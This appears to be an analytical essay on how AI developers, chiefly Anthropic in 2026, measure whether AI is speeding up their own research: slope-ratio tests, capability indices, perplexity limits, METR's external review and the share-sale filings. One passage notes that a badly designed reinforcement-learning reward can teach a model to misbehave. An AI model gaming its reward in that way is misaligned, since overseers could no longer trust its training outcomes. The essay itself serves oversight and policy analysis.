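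Such a trial is still worth running while people are willing to join it. A company could randomly select small projects for people to do without AI, decide in advance what counts as finished, and forbid participants from switching tasks during the timed hours. This would measure how much AI helps researchers far better than a survey would, though someone would still have to convert the result into a rate of progress.

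### Substitutes for the missing group

A developer without a comparison group can try to reconstruct the no-AI pace in other ways.

| Substitute | What it provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Old records | The pace before AI helped much, adjusted for growth in chips and staff | New human ideas look like help from AI |
| Held-out tasks | People's speed without AI on tasks kept aside for the purpose | The tasks become too easy or too unlike current work |
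| Staff estimates | The gain that researchers believe they get | People cannot observe the work they would have done |
| Models of research production | A conversion from faster research to faster progress | The constants are guesses |

Historical records are the best starting point because they show progress that actually happened, but they must be adjusted for present conditions, and that is their weakness. In Anthropic's illustration, compute and algorithms each improved 3-fold in a year, so effective compute grew 9-fold. Suppose effective compute now grows 81-fold a year, with training compute contributing a factor of 5. If algorithms would still have improved 3-fold without AI, effective compute would have grown 15-fold. On a logarithmic scale, that no-AI pace is 1.23 times the historical pace. The current pace is therefore 1.62 times the no-AI pace, although it is twice the historical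 one. The true ratio may be lower still, since more compute also allows more experiments, which improve algorithms.

An adjustment of this kind would have failed in 2024. The acceleration that Epoch AI links to reasoning models began when AI did little research, but someone extrapolating from earlier years could have mistakenly attributed it to AI's help with research. Extrapolation also becomes less reliable as the records get older. A developer extrapolating from 2024 in 2028 would have to account for four years of new methods, any of which people might have found without AI.

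A company can time people on held-out tasks once without AI, keep the tasks out of training data, and later give them to new models or to staff who use AI. This avoids the need for a steady supply of volunteers. METR lists fixed-task experiments among its options, and because the researchers choose the tasks, participants cannot withhold the ones best suited to AI. The company should collect the human times early, before its staff lose the habit of working without AI. The tasks need a clear ending, which excludes much of research, such as deciding which problem is worth a month's effort. They must also be hard enough that some recent models fail.

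An AI system that is good at a task may not help people do it better. According to The Decoder, METR pointed to earlier work in which people with AI sometimes did worse than people alone. A company should therefore test its staff and the AI together rather than infer the staff's gain from the model's score.

Staff estimates cover the whole job, including the parts no test measures. But researchers have to compare their week with a hypothetical one without AI, and someone hired in 2026 may never have done the job that way. METR (2026) tried to make the question more concrete by surveying people on how AI tools had changed the value they produced around March 2026. The survey also covered how respondents divided their time, what they spent on AI and how much money they would want in return for giving it up. Having to name a price is a useful check on careless answers, but the price does not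 measure speed. A person might want a lot of money to give up AI because it spares them tedious work, even if it doesn't help them produce much more.

METR thinks careful questions combined with records of how people spend their time could produce useful signals, even though the developers in its first trial had false impressions. Staff estimates are probably most useful for finding which parts of research have changed. A company could then test those parts directly.

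Models of research production need an outside estimate of how much faster researchers have become. Kwa bases this estimate on merged code and calculates that researcher output has more than doubled. Cotra works backwards from a doubling of progress to a 10-fold speed-up of labour, and notes that this agrees well with the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report.

The agreement is mildly encouraging, but Cotra considers figures substantially above or below 10-fold plausible, and staff may overstate their gain. If the true figure were 6, half of what they report, the same assumptions would put algorithmic progress at about 1.9 times the old pace instead of 2.5. Total progress would be about 1.6 times as fast, well short of double. The model still helps show which error matters most, and a developer should publish the result for a range of constants.

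### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

In the autumn of 2026, METR tried to estimate how much AI had contributed to faster progress at Anthropic. It had access to internal data on models, training compute and staffing, as well as surveys and interviews. It found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. METR tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. Other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025.

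Outsiders cannot check that share because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for it. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The finding about compute is firmer, since a company has exact records of its training runs, but separating AI's help from people's own good ideas is much harder.

The estimate also has an awkward consequence for Anthropic's test. If the old pace was 1 and the present pace is 2, the acceleration is 1, and AI supplies 0.8 of it. The remaining 0.2 would have happened anyway, which makes the no-AI pace 1.2:

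2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.67

Progress has doubled compared with the past, and AI supplies 80 per cent of the acceleration, but progress is still less than double the no-AI pace. Cotra judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, reading it as requiring a doubling of the historical pace and a plausible link to automation. An 80 per cent share easily satisfies that reading. The policy's wording also requires double the no-AI pace, and at that share, progress would have to reach about 2.7 times the historical pace to meet it.

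The evidence is too imprecise to show which side of the threshold Anthropic was on. Lorica reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR's baseline period ended in October 2025, when AI was already helping somewhat, so the pace without any AI was probably lower than this calculation assumes. Cotra quotes a securities filing from early November in which Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. That statement could therefore be right on either reading. But a developer that writes "double" for both comparisons should decide whether it would hold back at 1.67, and if not, should set a lower multiple for the no-AI pace.

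## Testing a new model against the earlier trend

Before a developer can work out how much of an acceleration comes from AI, it has to establish that progress has sped up. Anthropic introduced a test for this in April 2026, in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company plots the capability of its best models against time, fits one straight line to the earlier models and another to the recent ones, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. This acceleration ratio compares recent progress with Anthropic's own past trend.

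Anthropic uses the test mainly to rule out acceleration by AI. It reasons that if overall progress in capabilities has not sped up, AI cannot have sped it up. This inference usually holds, but it fails for a laboratory where AI's help is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. A steeper slope is less conclusive, because Anthropic still has to find out whether AI caused it and whether it will last.

### One scale for different tests

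The test needs a score that means the same thing for a model from 2023 and one from 2026, although the two have rarely taken the same benchmarks. Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index relies on item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives every model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D on the same scale. In its usual form, it predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

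score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent.

Suppose a is 0.1 for two benchmarks, one easy and one hard. An old model took only the easy one and scored 50 per cent, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. A new model took only the hard one and scored 75 per cent, which places it 11 points above that benchmark's difficulty. The two models can be compared through a third, which took both benchmarks and scored 75 per cent on the easy one and 25 per cent on the hard one. The hard benchmark is therefore 22 points above the easy one, and the new model is 33 points ahead of the old one. In practice, a computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once.

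In April, Anthropic's index drew on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few models had scores on both the internal benchmarks and those in Epoch AI's public data, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores directly with the public index.

Measuring a slope requires a unit of progress, which isn't needed to rank models. The formula treats two gains on a benchmark as equal if they multiply the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. This is a reasonable convention, but 10 points at the top of the scale may not represent as much progress as 10 points lower down. Stretching the top of the scale would make the recent slope steeper without changing any model's rank.

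### A ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

Anthropic uses each model's highest-scoring settings and leaves out any model that did not beat all the earlier ones. It then picks a break in the trend and compares the slopes on either side as a ratio. It tried three breaks, one at each of the three models before Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the jump, gives the slopes used to calculate the lowest and highest ratios.

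| Break placed at | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | About 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the difference comes from the later ones. Both later lines rise about 11 points to Mythos Preview. The rise takes about four and a half months from Opus 4.5 and two months from Opus 4.6, so the line from Opus 4.6 is more than twice as steep.

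With the break at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on just two models, which came out 61 days apart. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview 30 days later, the same increase in score would have given a ratio of about 2.9, even if the delay was only for extra safety checks and research had not slowed down. If the model had scored three points lower, the ratio would have fallen to about 3.1, and Anthropic describes the error bars on the score as quite large.

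Anthropic acknowledged that it had few data points but argued, probably correctly, that the past trend was steady enough for a real departure to be visible. However, the test could not show whether the departure was a doubling, because the range of ratios includes 2.

The company also checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It describes the ratio as relatively stable under those checks, but concludes that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with changes to the data and method. In another check, it recalculated the index as it would have stood at each past release, using only the data available then. This helps show whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears.

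### Opus 4.7 and the two comparisons

Claude Opus 4.7 came out on 16 April, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) describes it as a meaningful upgrade that beat Opus 4.6 on several key benchmarks but fell short of Mythos Preview. Whether Opus 4.7 counts as an advance therefore depends on which of the two earlier models it is compared with.

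Anthropic also compared both new models with the earlier trend. It fitted a line to its eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, which gave a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above this line and Opus 4.7 scored 1.0 above it. Dividing by the slope turns these gaps into time:

5.8 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.43 years, or about five months

1.0 ÷ 13.6 ≈ 0.07 years, or just under one month

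Mythos Preview arrived about five months ahead of the old trend, while Opus 4.7 was roughly on trend. The trend line rises about 0.3 points in nine days, so Opus 4.7 scored about 4.5 points below Mythos Preview.

Comparing a new model with one already assessed helps decide whether it needs a full new assessment. Opus 4.7 was less capable than a model that Anthropic had already assessed, so it was unlikely to need one. That comparison does not show whether progress is speeding up. The distance from the earlier trend is more informative about that, and it is steadier than the ratio of slopes because it doesn't require fitting a second line to two or three models.

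The position of Opus 4.7 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview had not accelerated Anthropic's research, though some readers took it as a sign of this. Anthropic's staff had been able to use an early version of Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks before Opus 4.7 came out. Opus 4.7 also had no effect on the ratio of slopes, because it did not advance the frontier. Claude Opus 4.8, released at the end of May, had no effect either, because Anthropic (2026) again judged it to be no advance on Mythos Preview. After these two releases, the company still had no new data point to check whether the steeper slope would last.

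### What caused the jump

Anthropic concluded that AI had not doubled the pace of progress. Its most direct evidence came from interviews that traced the gains to human research. Anthropic concedes that this is also the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details would reveal its research, though it gave outside reviewers more information. Interviews are also better at establishing who had an idea than how much AI helped to test it.

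Anthropic also followed up on early staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions on its own. The contributions were real, but smaller than they had first seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic notes that it checked only the positive claims, so the follow-up could correct exaggerations but not find overlooked contributions.

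Another of its arguments is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects help from earlier models, so it cannot show how much Mythos Preview itself will speed up research. This is correct, but only partly reassuring. If AI did cause the jump, the earlier models were responsible, and Anthropic would have had to reconsider its judgements that they were below its threshold.

Finally, Anthropic argued that its staff's fourfold productivity gain was far too small to double progress, which is the conversion that Redwood Research disputes.

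Outside commentators mostly pointed to scale, one of the explanations Todd considered likely. *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the Opus 4.7 system card, attributes the gap above the trend to the model's larger size. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also says scale likely contributed, and adds that Anthropic may optimise its models more for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate their scores on Anthropic's index. If size was the main cause, Anthropic was right that AI had not doubled the pace, but gave too much credit to human ideas.

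Later evidence makes the size explanation less certain. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on data Anthropic published in December, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including models that had advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. "Most" may not include Mythos Preview, so its training run could still have been unusually large.

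### Choices to make before the next model arrives

Anthropic published the results for all three breaks, which was more honest than choosing one after the fact. But the results range from 1.86 to 4.3, so they don't show whether the model crossed a threshold of 2. To get a usable answer, a developer has to settle the details of the test before it knows the new model's score.

A developer should first decide which models to include in the baseline and how to date them. Anthropic's rule of counting only models that advance the frontier is sensible, because a small, cheap model shows little about the company's best efforts. Dating the models is harder. Anthropic was using an early version of Mythos Preview internally 42 days before announcing it, and the old trend rises about 1.6 points in that time. Dating some models by announcement and others by first internal use could create or hide a noticeable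 jump.

Unreleased models raise a similar problem. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's strongest internal model in November scored 186.3 on its index, while its best released model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 179.4. A trend based only on releases would miss that lead. A developer should include internal models in the trend because they are the ones helping with research.

A baseline can also include the acceleration it should help detect. Suppose eight models are evenly spaced in time and lie on a straight line, and a ninth lands 5.8 points above it, as Mythos Preview did. If the developer refits the line to all nine models, its recent end rises by about 2.2 points, leaving the ninth model only 3.6 points above the trend. A model like Opus 4.7, which was 1.0 points above the old line, would be 1.2 points below the new one. Anthropic avoided this by ending the baseline at Opus 4.6.

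Excluding every accelerated model by hand would be risky, though, because the developer would have to decide which models were accelerated before running the test that is meant to show it. The developer can more safely end the baseline at a date before AI made much difference to its research and keep every frontier model up to that date, however unusual it looks. Even then, a long baseline averages two different paces if it spans April 2024, when growth in Epoch AI's public index sped up by 90 per cent.

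The break between the two lines needs a fixed date for the same reason. Anthropic placed its breaks at the three models before the newest one. If it did this at every release, the breaks would move forward and the earlier line would include more and more of the faster progress. Suppose capabilities rise by 14 points a year for two years and then by 28 points a year, with a release every three months. At the sixth release of the faster period, the three moving breaks would give ratios of about 1.4 to 1.6, while a break fixed at the change of pace would still give 2. A developer can try other breaks as a check, but it should decide in advance which one counts.

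The developer also has to choose whose models to include in the trend. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* favours comparing Claude models only with each other. This is the better choice for a threshold about AI speeding up the company's own research, because a rival's breakthrough would otherwise look like acceleration at Anthropic. But a single company produces few frontier models. Including other companies' models would provide more data and better show how fast capable models are arriving overall. A developer could publish both trends, as long as it specifies which one applies to the threshold.

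### When the benchmarks run out

Saturation makes a long trend harder to measure. When most models score close to the maximum on a benchmark, small errors in the score become large errors in estimated capability. With a steepness of 0.1, the difference between 50 and 51 per cent corresponds to 0.4 points of capability, but the difference between 98 and 99 per cent corresponds to 7 points. A few faulty questions could then change the estimate by more than half a year of progress would.

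This has happened to widely used tests such as MMLU, a 2020 benchmark of exam questions. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9 per cent and GPT-4 scored 86.4 per cent in 2023, but GPT-4.1 scored only 90.2 per cent in 2025. About 6.5 per cent of the questions contain errors, so no model can legitimately score much above 93 per cent. Companies have since stopped reporting MMLU results.

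Item response theory reduces the problem because it lets developers add harder benchmarks without starting a new scale. But in April, most of the benchmarks in Anthropic's index were too easy for Mythos Preview, which made its score more uncertain. Old models also score close to zero on the hardest new tests, so the index can compare distant generations only through a chain of models in between.

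Adding benchmarks to the index also changes old scores. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 a score of 159.46 in September, but the December figures in 机器之心 list Fable 5, the same underlying model, at 169.9. Comparing the September score with Fable 5.2's December score gives a gain of about 20 points, but the gain is 9.5 if both scores are from December. A developer should therefore republish the whole series each time it updates the index, calculate both slopes from the same version, and show how the update changed the earlier ratio.

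### Perplexity as a long-run yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a measure that does not depend on ever harder benchmarks. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), argues that developers should use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assign a probability to each possible next token. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

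Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes OpenAI's proposal that developers commit not to cross certain limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when the loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, falls to about 0.68 to 0.7. OpenAI's best unreleased model was at 0.732 in November.

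Such limits are caps on capability, not acceleration thresholds, but loss could also be used to compare models over long periods. A developer can run models from 2023 and 2026 on the same text, and neither will get close to a perfect score, since nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) says that loss has held up remarkably well while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

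Comparing models from different companies is harder. Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two models have the same total loss of 80 on a passage, the one that splits it into 100 tokens has an average loss of 0.8 and the one that splits it into 125 has 0.64. Dividing the total by the number of characters instead would solve this. Choosing the text is also difficult, because an old, secret text may eventually leak into the training data, while a recent text puts older models at a disadvantage by mentioning events that aren't in their training data.

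Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's own losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan regards loss as an excellent research tool, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The most important for measuring acceleration is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The figures in 机器之心 show how much loss leaves out as a result. Losses can be compared only within a company, but all the index scores come from Anthropic's version of the index.

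| Model | Loss after pretraining | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The relation between loss and the index is also unstable within a single model family. From Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the loss fell by 0.002 and the index rose by 4.7 points. From Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, the loss fell by 0.011, more than five times as much, but the index again rose by about 4.7 points.

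A baseline period with little improvement would badly distort an acceleration ratio. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Measured against those years, almost any later improvement in pretraining would look like a dramatic acceleration. 机器之心 reports METR's finding that OpenAI's loss has fallen about 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026, without a comparable acceleration in the capability index.

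In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured how much capability can change while perplexity stays the same. Ivanov studied 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026, and corrected for differences in how they split text. At a given perplexity, the models' scores on the public capability index rose by 6.9 points a year, about 52 per cent of the rate for the best models of this type (interval: 35 to 75 per cent). A fixed limit on perplexity would therefore allow capability to rise substantially. Ivanov doubts that the exact figure applies to the leading companies' closed models, for which it could be higher if a limit led the companies to put more effort into later training.

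The other two drawbacks Kaplan raises concern incentives. A developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how it ends pretraining, because customers don't pay for low loss. To make a model look worse on the capability index, it would have to sell a weaker product or misreport the results. A developer trying to stay below an acceleration threshold would have the same reason to understate its recent progress. Kaplan also fears that a limit on pretraining would push companies to use more reinforcement learning, in which a badly designed reward can teach a model to misbehave.

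Perplexity would therefore allow reasonably sound comparisons of pretraining over long periods, but not of AI progress as a whole. Kaplan proposes keeping it as an early warning, alongside the capability index and direct measures of how much AI speeds up research. It could also help explain a jump like the one in April. If loss falls sharply when the index rises, better pretraining is a likely cause, and if loss stays flat, the developer should look at later training. Neither result would show whether people or AI systems had made the improvement.

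## Deciding whether the threshold has been crossed: Anthropic from August to December 2026

In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet making its research twice as fast. Less than three months later, it announced that it had met its acceleration threshold. The pace need not have changed much in between, because the later assessment also included progress that Anthropic expected but had not yet made.

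### The August estimate

Anthropic published its second Risk Report, covering February to July, on 14 August. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company thought AI had made research significantly faster but did not yet believe that research was going twice as fast as it would without AI. In August, Anthropic was therefore comparing the pace of research with the pace without AI, not with the pace in a past period.

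ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low", although its best task-based tests had become too easy. The company turned instead to leading indicators, which are signs of how fast research is moving before the results appear in finished models. METR (2026) had recommended such evidence in its review of the February report. According to Zinner, Anthropic wrote that these indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2".

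Anthropic was also fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up of 2025, but believed that AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster pace. For example, a new training method can raise the pace for a while, and AI can then sustain that pace as the method's easy gains run out. AI's share of an acceleration therefore depends on the period measured, and a developer that reports a share should also report the period it covers.

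The private version of the report, which METR read, was less reassuring. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

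METR was right about this. The error in such an estimate is surely much larger than 0.03, so a central estimate of 1.97 would normally leave almost an even chance that the true value is above 2. Anthropic had reasons to put the chance lower, but the public could not learn from "less than 2" that the company considered the threshold within reach. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had found the August document moderately reassuring on the assumption that Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. The omission was numerically small, but it concerned the only number on which the threshold depended.

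In its review, METR found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking they had not. These views are compatible, and the practical question is how much doubt a developer may have before it must act. Anthropic's 2025 policy put the burden of proof on the company, and an estimate of 1.97 would presumably not have met it. Without a burden of proof in its framework, a developer can treat itself as below the threshold for months while admitting that it may have crossed it.

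### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR reviewed the August report as part of a larger investigation, whose results it published on the same day, 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR carried it out. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

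METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but neither requested nor received access to the models. It also learned when each model had become available to most of Anthropic's employees. Brinsa considers these dates among the most useful facts in the assessment because they put released and unreleased models on one timeline. They are also the natural dates to use in a study of how AI helps with research, since a model can start helping as soon as staff can use it.

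Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, whose results can be graded. An AI system that improves twice as fast at these tasks may be improving more slowly at choosing research questions, which nobody has a good way to score.

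### How firm the figure of 1.9 is

The benchmark evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the company also used for its slope test in April. METR estimated that scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, Anthropic had made as much progress in the past year as it would have made in about 23 months at the earlier pace, with an interval of 18 to 34 months. The threshold requires 24 months.

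Even this wide interval leaves out some uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of which models to include. METR also had to assume a distribution for the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, which affects how many points a given improvement is worth. Under other assumptions the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The data therefore cannot rule out that progress had barely accelerated.

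The reference period may also include a slow spell at Anthropic before late 2025, which would make later progress look faster than it was. Suppose Anthropic progressed at a pace of 1.1 for the first 13 months of METR's 19-month window and 0.8 for the last six. The average is about 1, so a present pace of 1.9 gives a ratio of 1.9. The ratio would be 1.7 if measured against only the first 13 months, and 2.4 against only the last six.

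News reports changed the reference period without saying so. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, and Cotra compared the year to October 2026 with the twelve months before it. METR's window is longer than either, and more than half of it is earlier than "a year ago" suggests. If progress was slow at the end of that window, the shorter comparisons would give a higher ratio than the one METR published.

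When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two possible explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, which would make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, in which case the figure for Anthropic alone may be better. METR did not settle which explanation is correct, and the answer matters a great deal for a threshold of 2.

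Unreleased models strengthen the case for acceleration. In April, Mythos Preview was Anthropic's only evidence that the trend had become steeper. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once at that point and otherwise continued at the old rate. The scores of newer internal models make that hard to defend. Mowshowitz also tracks the estimate over time, which was at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published about six weeks before METR's findings, then about 1.7 in a card for one of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, and then 1.9.

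The last step in that sequence came from adding recent internal releases to the data, although the sequence looks like a rapid acceleration during the autumn. A developer that publishes such a ratio with every model should show how much of each change comes from adding models to the data and how much from new progress. Otherwise readers may mistake more complete data for faster research.

### AI's share of the speed-up

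A steeper trend meets Anthropic's threshold only if AI plausibly caused a substantial part of the acceleration. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration in October, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share.

According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that some ideas used to go untested because implementing one took a day or two of work, and that staff tried far more of them with AI. This is a plausible way for AI to speed up discovery, provided that the extra ideas are nearly as good as the ones people would have tried anyway. But researchers presumably tested their most promising ideas first even before AI, so the extra experiments are probably worth less on average.

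Another person named hiring as probably the biggest factor, and acceleration from hiring does not count towards Anthropic's threshold. By Redwood Research's formula, progress at 1.9 times the old pace requires about 4.7 times the research labour if nothing else changes. For hiring alone to explain the acceleration, Anthropic would have had to multiply its research staff by nearly five on top of its usual growth, with every new hire as productive as existing staff. METR had the headcount data to test this. Outsiders have not seen that data, but hiring is more likely to explain part of the acceleration than all of it.

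Staff also used emoji reactions to vote in informal Slack polls on how much faster the best internal model made them at their own work. The 12-fold gain that Cotra found consistent with a doubling of progress comes from these polls. METR treated the answers as very loose evidence. The polls add little to the argument for 80 per cent, because people who enjoy a new model may be more inclined to vote, and voters can see how others have voted before they choose.

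### Evidence outsiders could not see

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's publications. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions and could disclose where a redaction affected an important finding. According to METR, Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The company said its purpose was to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

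Anthropic has a serious reason to withhold records that describe which methods work, since publishing them could spread the acceleration that the threshold is meant to guard against. But it also has a commercial interest in secrecy, and outsiders cannot tell which of the two explains a given redaction. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could also help other laboratories go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research.

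METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". The problem is worst for the parts of the threshold that a benchmark trend cannot settle, such as AI's share and whether continuing the trend is likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent this over the next year, but Mowshowitz says Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

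As a middle course, Anthropic could publish less sensitive summaries of the same evidence. It could give the growth of its research staff as a multiple, without giving the number of people in each team. It could also report how many of its leading indicators had passed 2, without explaining what each one measures. Competitors would learn little from either figure, and both would help outsiders judge the conclusion.

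### The share-sale filings

Anthropic announced its determination in a prospectus, the document that describes a company's business and risks before it sells shares to the public. It filed the first version, its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. According to Zinner, that version warned investors that Anthropic might notice a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

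A week later, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) made the warning more concrete. Anthropic now admitted that it had failed to notice such an acceleration in time in the past, and said that it "may imminently meet" its threshold. It explained that the evidence "is derived from lagging indicators". The admission deserves more attention than the forecast. Having missed one acceleration, Anthropic has good reason to act on its expectations next time, because its measurements of finished models will again come late.

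Anthropic took the final step on 10 November, when it wrote in *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it had determined that it met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It also deleted a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, which is a little odd, since its latest system card still put its newest model below the threshold.

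METR published its findings between the two amendments. This timing does not show that the findings changed Anthropic's mind, and the company had access to much of the same evidence all along. Anthropic told investors that it was still assessing the data and its implications, and that further reports would follow.

Anthropic's safety announcement appeared in a prospectus, which is an unusual place for one. At the proposed price of $70 to $78 a share, the sale of 825 million shares would raise about $58 billion to $64 billion. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in a prospectus, so companies have a strong reason to disclose risks and word them carefully. But prospectuses list so many risks that a warning that something "may" happen carries little information. The statement of 10 November is more informative because it reports a decision Anthropic had already made. Investors might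 also welcome the news that a company's research is speeding up, so the announcement should not be treated simply as an admission against Anthropic's interest.

Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. Someone who followed only the safety documents would have learned from the latest system card that the newest model was below the threshold and missed the determination.

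### Judging a model and judging a trajectory

That system card, for Claude Mythos 5.2, is dated 9 November, one day before the determination. Anthropic did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and the model did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. Zinner argues that this is compatible with the filing, because Anthropic was assessing a single model in the card and the direction of its research in the filing.

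For example, suppose a developer's reference pace is 1 unit of progress per quarter, and its models gained 1.6, 1.8, 1.9 and 1.9 units over the last four quarters. Its observed progress averages 1.8, which is below a threshold of 2. But early results from models still in training suggest gains of 2.4 and 2.6 in the next two quarters, which would raise the four-quarter average to 2.2. On the same day, the developer can truthfully report that its latest model does not meet the threshold and that it expects its progress to meet it within two quarters.

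This situation is likely because a model's help takes time to produce visible results. Mythos 5.2 can raise the pace only through its successors, so a test based on those results will always be applied to the newest model too early. In figures Anthropic published in December, its strongest internal model in November scored 6.9 points above Claude Fable 5.2, its best released model. The gaps between Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 were about 4.7 points each, so the company was already working with a model about one and a half releases ahead of what customers could use.

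Anthropic's policy allows a determination based on expectations, which outsiders can't check. In the example, the next two quarters might bring gains of 1.9 each instead of the expected 2.4 and 2.6. The four-quarter average would then be 1.9 and the determination would have been wrong, but nobody outside would know this unless the developer had published its forecast.

Anthropic has not published a forecast of how much its future models will accelerate research. Zinner notes that the filing does not specify which future models the company had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Forecasts for future models were also among the evidence that METR could not share. Anthropic could fix most of this with one sentence giving the measure, the reference, the expected ratio and the date by which it expected to reach that ratio. It could state the forecast as a ratio if absolute scores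 would reveal too much.

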